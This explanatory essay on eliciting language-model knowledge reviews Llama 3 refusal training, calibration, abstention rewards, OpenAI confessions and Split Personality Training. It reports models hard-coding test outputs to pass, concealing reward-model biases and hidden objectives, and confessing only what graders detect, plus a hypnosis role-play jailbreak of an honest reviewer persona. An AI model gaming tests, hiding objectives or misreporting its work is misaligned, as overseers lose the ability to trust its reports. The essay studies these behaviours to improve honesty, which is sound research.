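Developers can also train a model based on what it writes, without using its activations. If this already gets most of the model's knowledge into its answers, methods that read activations have little to add. The best evidence on whether demand for those methods was too low is therefore what developers have trained models to do instead.

### How Meta taught Llama 3 to decline

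Meta's report on its open models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), documents a production training method for factual answers. The team held that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than try to add facts. Earlier experiments, which Gekhman and colleagues summarize, had found that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model invent answers even about facts it knew before.

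The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to train on.

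Here is how the steps might sort three questions about a passage on a small town. The answers are invented.

| Question | Five sampled answers | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Which river runs through the town? | the right river, five times | answering |
| When did the town's bridge open? | 1887, 1894, 1902, 1911, 1923 (all wrong) | declining |
| Who designed the bridge? | "a local engineer", five times | no refusal, because the answers commit to nothing |

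Meta called this a knowledge probe, but it reads only text. It needs almost no human labelling because the passage supplies the right answer and the model grades the responses. Meta used a limited set of labelled examples only for sensitive topics, where the pretraining data often contains contradictory or false statements.

The procedure works only where some document already contains the answer. It can't produce a training example about whether the diamond is still in the vault if nobody has written down what happened to it.

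### Asking a model how sure it is

A model can decline to answer at the right moments only if something in it tracks which questions it is likely to get right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) looked for this in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters by measuring two probabilities. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown an answer it gave and asked whether that answer is true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before seeing a proposed answer, that it will get a question right. They trained an extra output to predict the share of the model's sampled answers that are right, so 12 right answers out of 20 would give a correct value of 0.6.

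They judged these estimates mainly by calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it rates at 70% are right 70% of the time. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. P(True) separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, and did so better when a model first saw several of its own attempts at the question.

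P(IK) carried over only partly to new tasks. After a model was trained on trivia, its P(IK) still helped predict which arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions it would get right, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint, although the training questions had included neither. To check whether P(IK) only reflected how hard questions are for anyone, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

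A second question is often enough to bring out what a model knows, without examining its activations. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

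But P(True) is limited as a way to elicit latent knowledge, because Kadavath and colleagues describe it as a judgment of whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". Where people are confidently wrong, a model could act as a human simulator, giving their mistake a high P(True) and still looking perfectly calibrated to them.

### Paying a model to abstain

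Reinforcement learning can turn this self-assessment into behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the common reward: a positive amount for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p).

This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, when

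p > λ / (1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answer only if p is above | Average reward for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

TruthRL trains with λ = 1. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, which would be awkward for a developer whose customers want different levels of caution. The 2026 paper proposes a method with finer control over the threshold, and reports that the method largely preserves general abilities and needs no recalibration after training. *I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

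A model can avoid all mistakes by declining every question, so rewarding abstention involves a trade-off between fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

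These methods fit easily into ordinary post-training because they change only the reward for an answer that a program or a judge already grades. They also inherit the grader's mistakes, because training teaches a model to estimate the probability p that the grader will accept its answer. This is nearly the same as the probability of being right when people can check the answer, but when they can't, the reward gives a model no reason to abstain if it is certain that the grader will accept its wrong answer.

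### OpenAI's confessions

Abstention helps when a model is unsure of a fact, but not when it knows it has broken an instruction or cheated on a test. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI addressed the second case by training models to write a separate confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training*, which compares its own method with this one, says the central design choice was to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. It also reports that the confessions had a low false negative rate, meaning they rarely omitted misbehaviour.

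An invented example shows why the separation matters. A model has passed a coding test by writing the expected outputs into its program, and the grader of its confession knows this.

| Confession | One grade for everything | Separate grades: task + honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "I solved the problem" | 0 | 1 + 0 |
| "I wrote in the expected outputs" | 0 | 1 + 1 |

If one grade covers both the task and the confession, detected cheating gets no reward, so admitting it scores no better than denying it. Admitting it scores worse than denying it if the grader would otherwise have missed the cheating. If the two are graded separately, admitting the cheating doesn't lower the task reward, and the model also gets the honesty reward. The task reward still favours cheating, but the developer at least finds out about it.

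The confession resembles the reporter that the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2021, except that the model writes the report itself and can draw on whatever its activations contain. The confession is also easier to check, because anyone who reads the code can see whether a program contains the expected outputs, while there might be no way for a person to see whether the diamond is in the vault.

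The old difficulty returns if the grader doesn't know about the cheating, because the model then earns the full honesty reward for saying "I solved the problem" and might even lose it for a true admission. A model that confesses only what its grader would find does as well in training as one that confesses everything. Separating the rewards removes a reason to lie, which may make honest confession the easier habit to learn, but it doesn't make the honesty reward more accurate.

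Some evidence suggests that honesty trained in one setting carries over to others. In another 2025 experiment, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then admitted to hidden objectives that the training hadn't covered. Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversations can improve its reports about itself. These research results don't establish that any released model was trained this way.

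### A persona that reviews the answer

Confessions come from the same weights as the main answer, so training them could in theory make that answer worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, to produce the honest report. The adapter stays off while the model answers the user. The researchers then switch it on and insert an instruction to review the answer. The model writes a review as an "honest persona" and ends it with a pass or fail flag. Software removes the review before the conversation continues. A developer could therefore make the persona as suspicious as they like without affecting the main answer.

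The researchers worried that reviews anyone could write from the answer alone would train a human simulator, so they gave the reviewer extra information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each task in two versions with different instructions. For example, both versions might ask the model to assess a user's essay, but only one would tell it to avoid upsetting the user. The model under study answered, and Claude then wrote the review after seeing the answers to both versions and knowing which was which. Filtering left 28,321 examples on eleven topics from six models.

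The extra information improves the labels, but the persona could still learn to predict what a reviewer with both sets of instructions would write, much like the 2021 report's simulator of a better-informed labeller.

The audit model in the main test was a Llama 3.3 70B counterpart of the model that Anthropic's autoencoder team investigated, and it concealed the same kind of invented biases. Half the test answers showed one of these biases.

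| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Persona, adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Persona, adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The researchers' headline comparison, 96% against almost 0%, uses two different measures. The audit model admitted to almost 0% of biased answers, but it averages 50% on the measure that gives 96%. The comparison with ordinary Llama is fairer, though that model had no training in writing reviews, so some of the 24-point gap may come from practice. The researchers accept that the persona relies partly on surface cues.

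The persona's written reviews are harder to explain that way. In one, it wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically", and in many it named the fictional Oxford study from the audit model's training documents. None of the persona's own training examples contained these biases. In some reviews, it described the exploit accurately but argued that it was legitimate in this case and passed the answer, so the flags understate what the persona revealed.

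It is less clear that the persona reads the computation that produced the model's answer. The best version keeps the adapter on for the whole text, so it reprocesses the question and answer with altered weights and computes new activations. The version that reads the original activations did worse, at 84.8%, or 87.3% when its training data came from the audit model itself. The persona may mostly be retrieving facts about the biases from the weights it shares with the audit model. That still elicits latent knowledge, but the weights might not store a model's reasons for one particular answer.

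*Split Personality Training* also compares fine-tuning with probes, which is rare. On Qwen3 14B, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the same pass or fail verdicts.

| | Linear probe | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the training data | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Topics left out of training | 81.0% | 90.6% |

The fine-tuned persona did better than the probes on new topics, contrary to the hope that probes would transfer better. This result comes from only one model and 720 examples.

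The persona failed on one topic, invented statistics, unless the training data included it. The researchers suspect that a model which makes up a figure may not represent the figure as false, so the persona would have nothing to admit. An automated attacker that targeted the persona directly could also talk it out of an honest review. The attacker needed about four attempts on average and often used a role-play about hypnosis. Adding the sentence "I note I am being jailbroken" to the instruction protected Qwen through 50 attempts but did not help Gemma.

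### Facts a model ranks correctly but doesn't say

Low demand is a good explanation only if these methods leave little of a model's knowledge unreported. Gekhman and colleagues made the most careful measurement of this unreported knowledge. They compared a probe with scores based on a model's outputs, using 1,000 sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

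One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Three methods gave these scores to the candidate answers on Gemma 2 9B. "Asked if true" is the probability that the model outputs "True" when shown the answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Asked if true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
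| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Going by the probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" beats three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so the model gets 3/8. Asking whether each answer is true gives 5/8, because "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" and "Volvo" loses to both "BMW Group" and "BMW". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. The gap between the probe and the best score based on outputs is therefore

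(1 − 0.625) / 0.625 = 60%.

The probe does better only at ranking the answers. It scores even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so a developer who used it to accept or reject individual answers would reject all six.

Llama 3's factuality procedure would probably train the model to say that it doesn't know the answer to this question, even though its activations favour the right one. About three in four sampled answers would be "BMW", which is informative but wrong, and about one in eighty would be "Volvo". The refusal would count as an improvement on a test because it replaces a false statement, and the result wouldn't show that the model had any knowledge to elicit.

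The practical gain from the probe was small. Across the three models, Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a final answer.

| How to choose the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable answer, built token by token | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample the probe ranks highest | 23.7% |
| The probe's choice, with the right answer added by hand | 32.0% |

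With a thousand samples to choose from, using the probe to pick an answer scores 1.4 points higher than taking the most probable one. Orgad and colleagues had already used a probe this way in 2024, choosing among 30 answers per question. The larger gain in the bottom row requires someone to supply the right answer, so it measures what the model can recognise rather than what a developer could elicit from it.

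The study's 40% average gap may also overstate how much is hidden. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the output-based scores had no training. Fine-tuning the model on those labels to judge its own answers might have closed part of the gap. Asking the model whether an answer was true already did better than every other output-based score, which is why the gap on Llama was so small. The three models tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the method was too expensive to run on larger ones. The size of the gap in current frontier models is unknown.

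### Tests that reward guessing

Developers might also see little value in honest reporting because their tests don't measure it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models leads them to keep giving false answers. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

Some errors come from pretraining and have nothing to do with hidden knowledge. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know one by memorizing it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the analysis predicts that a pretrained model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

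Post-training should teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

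A recent Claude model's test results illustrate the downside such grading can have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 12.1% of the questions in a multilingual factual test incorrectly and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. Suppose the remaining 32.7% were correct, and the model would have guessed correctly on one in five of the questions it marked "Unsure".

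| | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Unsure" | 32.7% | 12.1% | 32.7 | 20.6 |
| Guesses instead | 43.7% | 56.3% | 43.7 | −12.6 |

The guessing version would look 11 points better on an ordinary leaderboard, although more than half its answers would be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues don't think more specialised hallucination tests would be enough, since developers compete on the main benchmarks. They propose adding an instruction to the questions in those benchmarks to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule as the abstention reward above, with λ = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Because the threshold is in the question, one model can do well at every level of caution.

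The argument about guessing is mathematically sound, but its application to real models is an inference. Kalai and colleagues support it with a proof and a survey of benchmarks. They don't report a training run in which different grading made a model more honest. Public benchmarks also don't show what a company rewards in its own training. Claude's 55.2% suggests that at least one developer accepts a lower accuracy score to get fewer false answers.

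### Low value or poor measurement

Published work shows that developers wanted honest answers. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline when it didn't know. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes tests of whether the model rejects false premises, which it did 80% of the time, and whether pressure makes it contradict its own beliefs. OpenAI has trained models to confess. So "low demand" has to mean that developers saw too little additional value in getting honest answers from activations.

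The record supports that claim about motives only indirectly. In its account of factuality training, Meta explains why it taught the model to decline, but doesn't compare this with a probe or any other method that reads activations. The team might have rejected such methods as not worthwhile, or never considered them. The published results would have given it little reason to switch, since asking a model again often exposes its mistakes and choosing answers with a probe adds only a point or two.

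Poor measurement weakens this argument, because developers can't value a gain that their tests don't measure. But better grading would not necessarily create demand for eliciting latent knowledge. If benchmarks began to penalize wrong answers, the obvious response would be to reward abstention in training, which requires no access to activations and uses answer keys that developers already have.

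Better grading also doesn't help with questions that have no answer key. A benchmark can show that a model guesses about birthdays because somebody knows the birthdays, but it can't measure how often a model misreports something that nobody else knows. Eliciting latent knowledge is mostly valuable in those cases. Low measured demand is therefore good evidence that these methods add little to ordinary factual answers, but very weak evidence about the problem that the Alignment Research Center posed. The recent interest in internal monitors, as written reasoning becomes less informative, suggests that some developers no longer treat that problem as the same as improving factual answers.
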